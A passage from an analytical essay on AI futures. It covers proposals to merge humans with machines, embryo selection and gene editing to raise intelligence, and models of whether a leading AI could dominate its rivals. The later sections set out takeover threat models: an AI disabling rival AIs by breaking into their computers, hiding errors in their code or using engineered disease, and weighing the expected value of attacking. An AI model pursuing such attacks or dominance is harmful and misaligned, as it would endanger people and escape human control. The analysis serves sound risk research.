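Buterin discussed merging with machines in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Wiblin called it a false hope. He thought dangerous AGI might arrive within five or ten years, before interfaces were good enough, and he doubted that people would have anything to contribute even if the interfaces did arrive. He compared merging to building a fast aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow it down. He argued that businesses and armies that dropped the human part would beat those that kept it.

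Buterin replied that intelligence differs from flight. An engineer can define flight as a mathematical problem, but success in human society often depends on politics, which involves signalling, deceiving and detecting deception. Evolution has prepared people well for that. He added that developers already build AI "around a bird", because they train it on vast amounts of text and video that people made.

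His point about politics is a fair reason to expect people to remain useful for a while. The point about training is weaker. People helped to make the AI, but an AI that has learned from a million authors doesn't need any of them when it runs. It could learn about politics from them too. In chess, a person working with a program could still beat a program alone for some years after computers beat the world champion, but today's programs gain little or nothing from human help.

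Suppose a person merges with a machine, and the brain and the machine each provide one unit of capability. If engineers improve the machine to 1,000 units and the brain stays the same, the brain's share falls from 50% to 0.1%. The merged person is far more capable than before, but almost all of that capability would remain if the brain were gone. So counting the whole merged person as human could make the human share of the world's capability look much larger than it is.

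Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part. He was thinking of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy of emulated people. These people would face the same competition as Bostrom's digital workers, and Buterin feared that the survivors might become less and less conscious. He said that if he lived in such a world, he might leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light, which might save him but would not solve the problem for everyone else.

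Wiblin suggested that hybrids might survive if governments banned AI that worked without a human part, though he thought this would be very hard to do. The suggestion is also in tension with Buterin's argument, which starts from the claim that only an extremely powerful world government could stop people from building superintelligence. If such a ban were possible, people would have less need to merge. Buterin could answer that hybrids would enforce the ban better than today's governments, but they would have to become powerful enough to enforce it before anyone built an independent superintelligence.

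A person might still matter by choosing the goals. Shareholders don't need to manage a factory better than its director, as long as the director works for them. In a merged person, the brain could likewise set the goals and leave nearly all the work to the machine. But the machine would have to be aligned with the brain, so someone would still have to solve the alignment problem, which merging was supposed to avoid.

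Supervising the machine would also slow it down. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users of these interfaces intend, even from limited and noisy signals. If the person has to confirm each interpretation, the hybrid can move only as fast as the person. It can move faster if the AI acts on its best guess, but the person may then learn only afterwards how the AI interpreted them. Buterin's safety argument depends on feedback at each step, while his argument about competition gives people a reason to skip it.

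A device that could write to the brain might also change what its user wanted. An independent AI would have to persuade or threaten people to win their support, while an implant might get it more directly. If an update went wrong, the user couldn't simply put the implant away, as they could a phone. Buterin admits that reading and writing minds is dangerous, and he wants an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work. So far, though, Neuralink and Merge Labs are private companies, and one of Merge's funders also sells AI.

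Wiblin also asked whether being looked after by superior beings would be so bad, since he had enjoyed his childhood. Buterin replied that many people would hate it, citing those who keep working after making tens of millions of dollars, but he accepted that others might feel differently. People living under superintelligent guardians would be safe only if the guardians remained kind, though merged people whose machines did nearly all of their thinking would depend on those machines in the same way.

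## The case for raising human intelligence before building superintelligence

Buterin and Musk want people to keep up with AI while it improves, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligence while biologists find ways to raise human intelligence. People who are much better at solving the alignment problem would then take it on. They would not have to outthink a superintelligence, because nobody would build one until they knew how to make it safe. The plan therefore avoids the need to keep pace with AI, which makes merging so difficult, but it works only if the halt lasts.

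### Why cleverer people might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website. They think alignment is probably solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who would have to succeed on the first attempt that matters. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and find a theory of intelligence that holds up on that attempt. They don't claim that this would be easy or certain to work.

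Supporters of this approach also say that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced child would still grow up among other people, want friends and resent being cheated, and her reasons for doing things would usually make sense to others. People have long practice at judging one another's characters, which they don't have with neural networks, so they would have some chance of telling which enhanced researchers were really kind.

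Smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. They could design better treaties and laws and speed up science and medicine. A patient who hopes superintelligence will cure her disease has less reason to want it built soon if human scientists are already close to a cure.

But while a cleverer humanity might be wiser, it might also build AGI sooner. MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, discussed one method of enhancement in a 2013 blog post, *New Paper*, and said it was unclear whether the method would help. The work of building AGI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so a larger supply of clever people might speed up the building more than the safety work. A halt would prevent this if everyone obeyed it, but cleverer people would also be better at evading it, for instance by finding algorithms that need fewer chips.

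It is also uncertain how much intelligence would help. Einstein, for example, spent his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and didn't find one. Enhancement could make a great difference if alignment researchers mainly lack ability. But if they mainly lack experience with very capable systems, a halt would prevent enhanced researchers from gaining that experience too.

### Methods and money

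If Anyone Builds It recommends a 2024 overview of methods for raising human intelligence by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher. He wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that would be an IQ of 205. If IQ followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach it, and only around 100 billion people have ever lived.

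Benson-Tilsen's overview includes brain implants and emulation, but he puts most of his hope in choosing or changing the genes of future children. Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, but researchers can compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to see which genetic variants tend to go with higher scores, without knowing what the variants do.

This work gets little philanthropic money. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, invited applications for research on "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It expects to award $2 million to $4 million and announce its choices by the end of November. Merge Labs reportedly raised more than sixty times as much in its first round. The Fund hopes enhancement will help humans "keep pace with AI". That aim is closer to Buterin's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's, so people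 can support the research without supporting a halt.

### Choosing one embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. To select for intelligence, it would add up the estimated effects of a great many variants to give each embryo a *polygenic score*, and then transfer the one with the highest score. The average benefit over choosing at random is:

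**expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the genetic predictor**

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws tends to be. The spread is how much one couple's possible children differ. The accuracy is the correlation between the score and what it predicts when comparing siblings with one another.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, they simulated ten million couples and assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points on average. The formula gives the same answer, 1.54 × 7.5 × 1 = 11.5, if the predictor captures every genetic difference that affects IQ.

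Real predictors are much less accurate. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Testing on siblings matters because a score can look accurate merely by identifying children from well-off families, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains in its survey of companies that already sell embryo selection, and that would not help a couple choose among their own embryos. Between siblings, the new score had an effect of 0.355, which can stand in for accuracy in the formula. Combining this result with a smaller American sample and correcting for the imprecision of the intelligence tests raises the figure to 0.448.

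These accuracies are for people's measured intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5-point spread covers only genetic differences. Upbringing and chance make siblings differ more than that. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the spread is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. The gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.355 = 5.8 points, half of Shulman and Bostrom's estimated gain. With the corrected accuracy, it is 7.3 points, 37% less than their estimate. The other rows below use the same formula for other numbers of embryos.

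| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum | Gain with perfect genetic knowledge | Gain with the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1–2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 4.4–5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.8–7.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.4–11.9 points |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos less than doubles the gain. Most couples have far fewer than a hundred, and some embryos that reach the womb do not become babies.

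Estimates of the gain have changed as predictors have improved. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports an earlier simulation in which the best of ten embryos gained 3 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit for scores that use common variants at about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, calculates that even an ideal score of the usual kind would give only about 6. The new score already roughly matches that last figure, so either the figure was too low or the new result is slightly too high. The makers of the new score sell it commercially and haven't published their full method, which is a reason to want independent tests.

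A gain of six IQ points could matter if everyone had it, even though it would not turn an average child into an alignment researcher. Raising a population's average IQ from 100 to 106 would multiply the number of people above 145 by about 3.5, because so few people are that far above the average now. If only one family in a hundred took part, that number would grow by about 2.5%.

Embryo selection is the safest genetic method, since the couple could have had any of the embryos anyway, but it is unreliable for any particular child. Live Science's *Will parents soon have the power to decide how tall or intelligent* reports that a child's IQ could differ from the prediction by nearly 20 points in either direction. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestors were not European. The new score kept 64% of its predictive strength among African American children, so equal access to clinics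 would still bring unequal benefits. Collecting eggs carries medical risks, and some people object to discarding embryos for any reason. Government pressure on couples to use selection would raise a more serious objection, because many states forcibly sterilised people in the twentieth century in the name of better heredity.

### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful method, *iterated embryo selection*, which fits several generations of selection into a few years:

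1. Score a batch of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

Only embryos from the last round would become children. Shulman and Bostrom thought that growing the eggs and sperm might take six months or less. If each round added 5.8 to 7.3 points, five rounds would add 29 to 37, and reaching Benson-Tilsen's goal would take 15 to 19 rounds, or roughly eight to ten years. *SRG 4*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes the possible result as a population whose average member would be smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

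This estimate is probably too high. Each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. Researchers also base the scores on data from existing people and assume that the effects of different variants add up. That assumption may be roughly true for ordinary people but badly wrong for a genome unlike any that has ever occurred. Chicken breeding shows that selection can change a trait a great deal but can also do harm. Modern meat chickens grow several times faster than their ancestors and often have leg and heart problems.

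The main technical obstacle is turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. Scientists have done this with mouse cells. The EA Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first human birth from such cells. The cells need both the right DNA and the right chemical marks on it, which control when genes switch on. Benson-Tilsen regards those marks as the main unsolved problem.

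Even if the cells looked healthy, the first child born this way would be part of an experiment she could not have agreed to, and some faults might not appear until she was an adult. Repeatedly crossing related embryos would also cause inbreeding. A laboratory could avoid this by starting with many donors, but the child would then be less closely related to the couple who raised her.

Public opinion is another obstacle, though perhaps a temporary one. In surveys cited by the EA Forum entry, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to IVF were similar until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. But iterated selection may not gain acceptance as IVF did, because IVF let infertile couples have children of their own, and iterated selection would give parents a child less closely related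 to them.

### Changing genes directly

Embryo selection depends on a good combination of genes arising by chance, whereas editing would change chosen variants directly. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) points out that editing could therefore help a couple with only one embryo, for whom selection is useless.

Editing requires more knowledge than selection. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it along with a neighbouring variant that affects intelligence. Selection can still use the first variant as a marker, but editing it would not change intelligence.

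Another difficulty is that most variants have tiny effects, so a large gain would require many edits. If each successful edit added a tenth of a point (an invented figure), a gain of 30 points would require 300 edits. Even if each had a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 300 were harmless would be only about 5%. Any damage could also pass to the child's descendants. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. He had tried to change only one gene, but his work was widely condemned and a court later sent him to prison.

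Editing the brains of adults would avoid the problem of consent and the wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan argued in a 2023 analysis, which If Anyone Builds It lists as reading, that this might be possible. Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful, because the editing machinery would have to reach an enormous number of brain cells without damaging them, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. He puts the optimistic limit on the gain at two or three standard deviations. That would still be huge, but nobody has yet shown that editing can make a healthy adult any cleverer.

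### A child conceived in 2028

A child conceived in 2028 will be about 20 in 2048 and will probably need several more years to become an expert. If her parents use the embryo selection available now, she can expect a gain of around six IQ points. Much larger gains would come later. If the first birth from laboratory-made eggs or sperm happens in 2033, as the forecast suggests, and the first child from iterated embryo selection is born five years later, that child will turn 20 in 2058.

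AI developers expect to move much faster. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If it meets that target, the system could be at work before a child conceived in 2028 is born. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when that child would be about three.

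Even if AGI is decades away, the plan may have too little time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, and superintelligence might take longer. But in 2050 the child conceived in 2028 would be about 21, and the first child of iterated selection would be 12. AI might speed up the biological research, but the children would still take as long to grow up. Without a halt, enhanced researchers would have a decade to work before AGI only if it arrived considerably later than the median expert expects.

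A halt would therefore have to last about thirty years. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40% chance of lasting that long. Shortening the wait to twenty years would raise the chance to 54%, so speeding up the biology would be valuable even if it still took decades. The yearly risk of collapse might grow as chips and algorithms improved.

The halt would help ordinary researchers too. Thirty years is longer than anyone has worked full-time on AI alignment so far, and these researchers might solve the problem before the enhanced children grew up. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for enhancement therefore depends on their pessimism about today's researchers, though their case for a halt does not. If governments could enforce a ban for thirty years, they might also decide to keep it, and then nobody would need to align a superintelligence.

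### Could the enhanced people be the danger?

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He thinks society would come to depend on them for new ideas and economic growth, and would then be at their mercy if their interests differed from everyone else's.

Millidge's argument depends on how little control anyone has over another person. A developer can pause an AI, copy it, restore an earlier version and run the same test a thousand times. The developer also chooses its training data and can inspect some of its internal workings. Parents can do none of this with a child. If one in ten enhanced children grew up to be brilliant and ruthless, nobody would find out for about twenty years, and nobody could retrain them. Success with one child would not carry over to the next either, because children, unlike copies of a program,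 differ from one another. Millidge concludes that enhancement's only advantage is that it would happen later, which gives people more time to prepare.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, rejects that conclusion. Its central argument is that similar beings tend to have similar values. If people raised in present societies have fairly good values, then slightly altered people raised in slightly altered societies probably will too. An AI produced by training differs from present people far more than those altered people would.

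Millidge is right that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, but control matters less when things usually turn out well without it. Parents can't read their children's thoughts, yet very few children grow up to be murderers. This is a good answer for gains of six or even thirty IQ points, because plenty of people are already that clever and we know roughly how they behave. It is weaker for an IQ of 205, because nobody has met such a person and such an unusual genome might alter character as well as intelligence.

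According to the reply, change would also be slower. Each generation takes decades to grow up, so governments could watch the first enhanced children and change the law before there were many more. Voters and politicians would have a better idea of what to expect from a million Einsteins than from a million AIs. Enhanced people would also need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, which makes them less likely to make the planet uninhabitable.

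They would also grow up in many different families, schools and countries, and no company would own them. One reader commenting on the reply wrote that it would be tolerable if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% could deal with them. This is the spare-parts argument for many AIs, but it is stronger here because separate families are likely to make different mistakes.

A government could remove most of that protection by raising ten thousand enhanced children in its own boarding schools, where it would have twenty years to teach them loyalty. The protection therefore depends on parents being free to choose enhancement and bring up their children as they like.

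Another reader worried that humanity might split into a very clever caste and everyone else. A third replied that this was unlikely for at least a few generations. This reader expected a continuum instead of two groups, because the technology would spread slowly and visibly, parents would want different amounts of it, and chance would keep blurring the results. The wide uncertainty about each child's IQ supports this argument for ordinary selection, but less so for iterated selection, where a gain of 60 points would leave little overlap between enhanced and ordinary people.

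The reply goes too far in discussing a scenario where enhanced people kill everyone else. It calls this very bad but says there is some consolation in the future still being human. That might matter to someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species, but anyone who wants to protect the people alive at the time should consider the killing a catastrophe.

A single enhanced person would be very unlikely to become a relative superintelligence. She would think at roughly human speed, need sleep and be unable to copy herself. According to the reply, brains also cannot grow much larger, and the human gene pool contains only so many useful variants. But a large group of enhanced people might eventually outdo the rest of humanity in science and business. Millidge estimates that a trillion dollars would pay for ten million enhanced children if each cost $100,000. As long as they competed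 with one another, they would be more like a new upper class than a single ruler, though ordinary people could still lose most of their influence.

The quickest way for a few enhanced people to gain power over everyone else would be through the AI they were supposed to make safe. If only three hundred researchers understood how to align a superintelligence, governments would have to rely on them to say when the halt could end. Governments would also have to take their word for whose orders the finished system would obey, because no ordinary official could check.

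## Does a lead in capability become dominance?

Raising human intelligence would take decades, so it could help only if no AI became dominant first. People have long disagreed about whether one AI could get far enough ahead to dominate. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Yudkowsky thought a small team might build a self-improving program like Bostrom's seed AI, and that it might go from unremarkable to more capable than the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, before anyone could copy it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion".

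Hanson replied that earlier revolutions had not worked like that. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but the first people to adopt them did not end up owning everything, because others copied them or traded with them. He expected AI to improve through many separate inventions spread across many firms.

Both men argued largely from analogy because there was no capable AI to study. Researchers have now measured how far ahead the leading developers are and how much AI speeds up AI research. To interpret those figures, we also need some idea of how long a lead must be to become dominance.

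### Attack time, defence time and lead time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple way to think about this in *The Polarity Problem*. Suppose one AI, Alpha, becomes able to plan an attack on its rivals, and another, Beta, reaches the same stage later. The gap between them is the lead time. The attack time is how long an AI takes to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The defence time is how long an AI takes to make itself safe from such attacks. In this *Lag-Attack-Defense model*, Alpha becomes dominant if:

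**attack time < defence time + lead time**

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare, a defence takes 10, and Alpha has a lead of 60 days. Alpha can strike on day 20, but Beta cannot start its defence until day 60, so Alpha wins. If the lead is only 5 days, Beta finishes its defence on day 15, before Alpha can strike.

Beta loses when Alpha has the longer lead, even though defence is twice as fast as attack. If defence were slower than attack, Alpha would win with a lead of an hour.

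Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use probabilities. Suppose the three times are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 40 days for attack, 20 for defence and 30 for the lead, and a standard deviation of 10 days each. Alpha wins if defence time plus lead time is longer than attack time. The difference averages 20 + 30 − 40 = 10 days, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10² + 10²), or about 17.3 days, so Alpha's chance of winning is about 0.72.

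The result is very sensitive to the lead. Alpha's chance drops to 0.28 if the average lead is 10 days and rises to 0.95 if it is seven weeks. The assumption that attack and defence times are independent is also doubtful, because whatever speeds up attacks may speed up defences too. If the two times always rose and fell together, the chance in the original example would be 0.84.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack will be faster at first, at least in computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. There is a 99% chance that the attacker found one the defender missed. But if the defender finds and fixes 99 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the attacker has only a 10% chance of knowing the one that remains. Abundant cheap AI labour could therefore favour defence, provided the defenders get to use it in time.

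According to the July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic let partner organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This is good evidence that AI can find flaws on a large scale, but weaker evidence that defenders are winning, because many people are slow to install the fixes.

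### Would the leader attack?

So far, Alpha attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then suppose that each AI compares the expected value of its options. Alpha should attack if its chance of winning is greater than:

**(value of leaving Beta alone − value of a failed attack) ÷ (value of winning − value of a failed attack)**

If Alpha values winning at 100, peace with Beta at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 0.6, so it attacks at 0.72. If trade with Beta raises the value of peace to 80, the threshold rises to 0.8 and Alpha does not attack. If peace is worth 60 but a failed attack does Alpha little harm and is worth 50, the threshold falls to 0.2. Dominance is therefore less likely if rivals can punish a failed attack by retaliating or refusing to trade.

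Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more to an AI than peace, because a surviving rival could interfere with its plans or attack it later. This is plausible for an AI with unlimited ambitions, but an AI whose goals need few resources would have much less to gain.

Alpha might also not know that it is ahead. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be about 30 days ahead or about 30 days behind. If it is behind, it can win only if its attack is quick enough to make up for the late start, which has a chance of about 0.002 in the example. Its overall chance of winning falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Beta might also strike first, which makes defense more attractive to Alpha.

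Dominance is even harder with more rivals. If Alpha had to defeat four AIs like Beta, and the four contests were independent, its chance of defeating all four would be 0.72⁴, or about 0.27. The real chance might be higher, because an AI that can attack one rival quickly can probably attack the others quickly too. But Alpha would have to divide its effort among them, and each additional rival might attack first.

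Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that keeping AIs uncertain about one another's capabilities could prevent attacks. This conclusion depends on their assumption that AIs do not bargain. Political scientists often blame war on uncertainty about who would win, because two sides that agreed on the likely result could settle without fighting. In a later paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this reasoning to humans and AIs, and argues that war between them is more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

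The earlier paper leaves bargaining out because Alpha might not keep a deal. If Beta gave up some of its computers in return for peace, Alpha could take them and then attack a weaker Beta. So secrecy may help when no agreement would hold, but it could cause a war that a reliable treaty would have prevented.

The model also describes AIs disabling one another, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a fight with humanity would be more like a conventional war. An AI that shut down all its rivals would still face governments with nuclear weapons, and it might still need human workers to keep its data centres running. The 0.72 is therefore the chance of becoming the only powerful AI, which would remove any help the other AIs might have given people but would not by itself defeat humanity.

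### How much is a lead worth?

Being a month ahead matters more when AI improves quickly. Millidge's condition for dominance is that an AI's capability must double in much less time than its lead over its nearest competitor. If Alpha and Beta improve at the same steady rate, and Beta follows the same path later, then:

**Alpha's capability ÷ Beta's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)**

| Lead | Capability doubles every four months | Every month | Every week |
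|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 128 |
| Four months | 2 | 16 | about 170,000 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 128 | over a billion |

If Alpha has a seven-week lead over Beta and capability doubles every four months, Alpha is only about 30% more capable. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes Alpha 128 times as capable. A small lead could therefore become huge if AI progress sped up sharply, because Alpha would reach the period of rapid growth first.

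Even then, we can't tell from the ratio alone who would win a fight. Economists sometimes model conflict by assuming that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the same rule applied to capability, a ratio of 1.3 would give Alpha a 57% chance of beating Beta, and a ratio of 128 would give it more than 99%. But in some contests a small advantage improves the odds much more than this, and others depend on luck or on who defends the better position.

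The table takes its four-month figure from a different measurement, the rate at which AI models' *time horizons* double. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates these horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

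A longer time horizon does not bring a proportional increase in power. In METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, about five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60, but that does not make it five times as likely to win a war. Moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks might give an AI no military advantage, or a large one if two hours were just enough to break into a rival's computers. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newest models are the hardest to judge.

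Millidge doubts that AI built with current methods could double its capability every week. Training a new model often takes three to six months, and companies need months or years to build data centres and connect them to enough power. Yudkowsky's early scenarios assumed that an AI might think at roughly the speed of a computer's processor, which performs billions of steps per second. Current AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words, per second.

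An AI could avoid the wait for training if it learned new skills while it worked, as people do. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported little sign of this in a test where models repeatedly played a complicated board game. This is only a weak reason to expect slower progress for now, because a single new method could change the result.

### How far ahead are the leading developers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

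A developer can lead for longer than any of its models, because it can replace its leading model with a better one. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. But leads are often very small. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Groups outside the top few companies are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had grown slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps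 ranging from four to 14 months.

The four-month figure may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 index points and finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates differ partly because the top score rose unusually quickly in early 2026.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and the best model may be one its developer has not released. If every company held its models back for three months, the published gaps would still be about right, but if only the leader did so, a lead that looked like seven weeks would really be almost five months. Mythos shows that a company can have an unusually capable system for some time while most outsiders cannot use it.

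How much an AI could do in seven weeks also depends on the kind of attack. Millidge thinks the fastest attacks would be breaking into a rival's computers to delete its models, or hiding small errors in its code so that its next model turned out worse. An engineered disease might take weeks or months. Buying up the world's chips or winning political power would probably take too long, because elections are years apart and competitors would meanwhile be catching up.

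An attack that needed new technology would take longer still. An AI with seven weeks and no laboratory could do little with a plan for microscopic factories, even a brilliant one. In an essay for Epoch, Denain and Ho complain that predictions about superintelligence often assume rapid progress in AI and then ignore how hard the resulting machines would be to build.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

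The published leads are too short for dominance at the current rate of progress, unless attacks turn out to be much easier than defences. They might be long enough if AI research started to accelerate by itself, which people usually call recursive self-improvement. In a July note published by METR (2026), two researchers point out that some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to AI research, while others mean research with no humans involved.

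The two researchers' paper with seven other economists asks a more precise question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, want to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model can help to find still better algorithms. The process accelerates by itself only if this product is greater than 1:

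**return to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms**

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They also estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. The product is therefore greater than 1 if each extra index point increases research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

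Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, staff surveyed by Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make the staff roughly nine times as productive.

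Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. All these numbers come from people's own impressions of their productivity. But they are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may help much more than earlier ones did.

There are signs that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the research goes, since an experiment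 designed by an AI may still have to wait for chips.

Faster research has not yet produced a visible explosion in capability. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024. The rate has been fairly steady since then, even though companies have spent far more on chips and used much more AI in their research. We should expect a steady rate if AI's help has so far roughly made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but progress could still speed up later.

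An acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. The total falls from 100 hours to about 50 and stays there until AI can speed up the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also think AI might become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, without becoming much better at messier ones. An AI with that kind of lead might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at diplomacy or running an army.

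Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding AI agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste. By contrast, in one simulation from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and simulated growth becomes infinite within six years.

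That result only partly supports the idea of a single dominant AI, because some of the growth in the simulation comes from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research and discoveries in one field help another. A single company would find it hard to keep all of those gains to itself, which was roughly Hanson's point in 2008. If the acceleration came mainly from software inside one company, Yudkowsky's picture would be closer to the truth. The METR note does not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

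### Coalitions against the leader

A leader can be stronger than each of its rivals and still lose to several of them together. If the leader is 1.3 times as capable as each rival, two rivals have more capability between them than it does. If it is 128 times as capable, it would take 129 rivals to outmatch it, assuming they could combine their abilities without waste.

Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where more land supports more cities, and more cities make it easier to conquer more land. Against the computer, a player with an early lead usually becomes unbeatable, but human opponents see this coming and join forces against the leader. Millidge says these games often produce two alliances of nearly equal strength, and he expects several AIs of similar power to settle into a similar balance.

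The alliance has to form in time. Between 1792 and 1815, European states formed seven coalitions against France, and France beat or outlasted the first five. Its opponents could try again because France never disabled all of them at once. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a successful attack is permanent. If Alpha needs 20 days to prepare one, its rivals have only those 20 days to notice, agree on a plan and carry it out.

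Each rival would also be tempted to let the others take the risk of fighting Alpha. Alpha could encourage this by offering one of them a share of the winnings to stay out, exploiting divisions among its opponents as Cortés did. The rivals also could not unite against a leader they had not identified, yet Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AIs to be unsure who is ahead so that none dares to attack. Publishing reliable tests of new systems would help a coalition identify the leader, but it might also show the leader that it could safely attack.

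The argument for coalitions is fairly strong if several developers stay within a few months of one another and capability takes months to double. It is much weaker if one developer has a long hidden lead or if growth becomes very fast.

### Attacking too early

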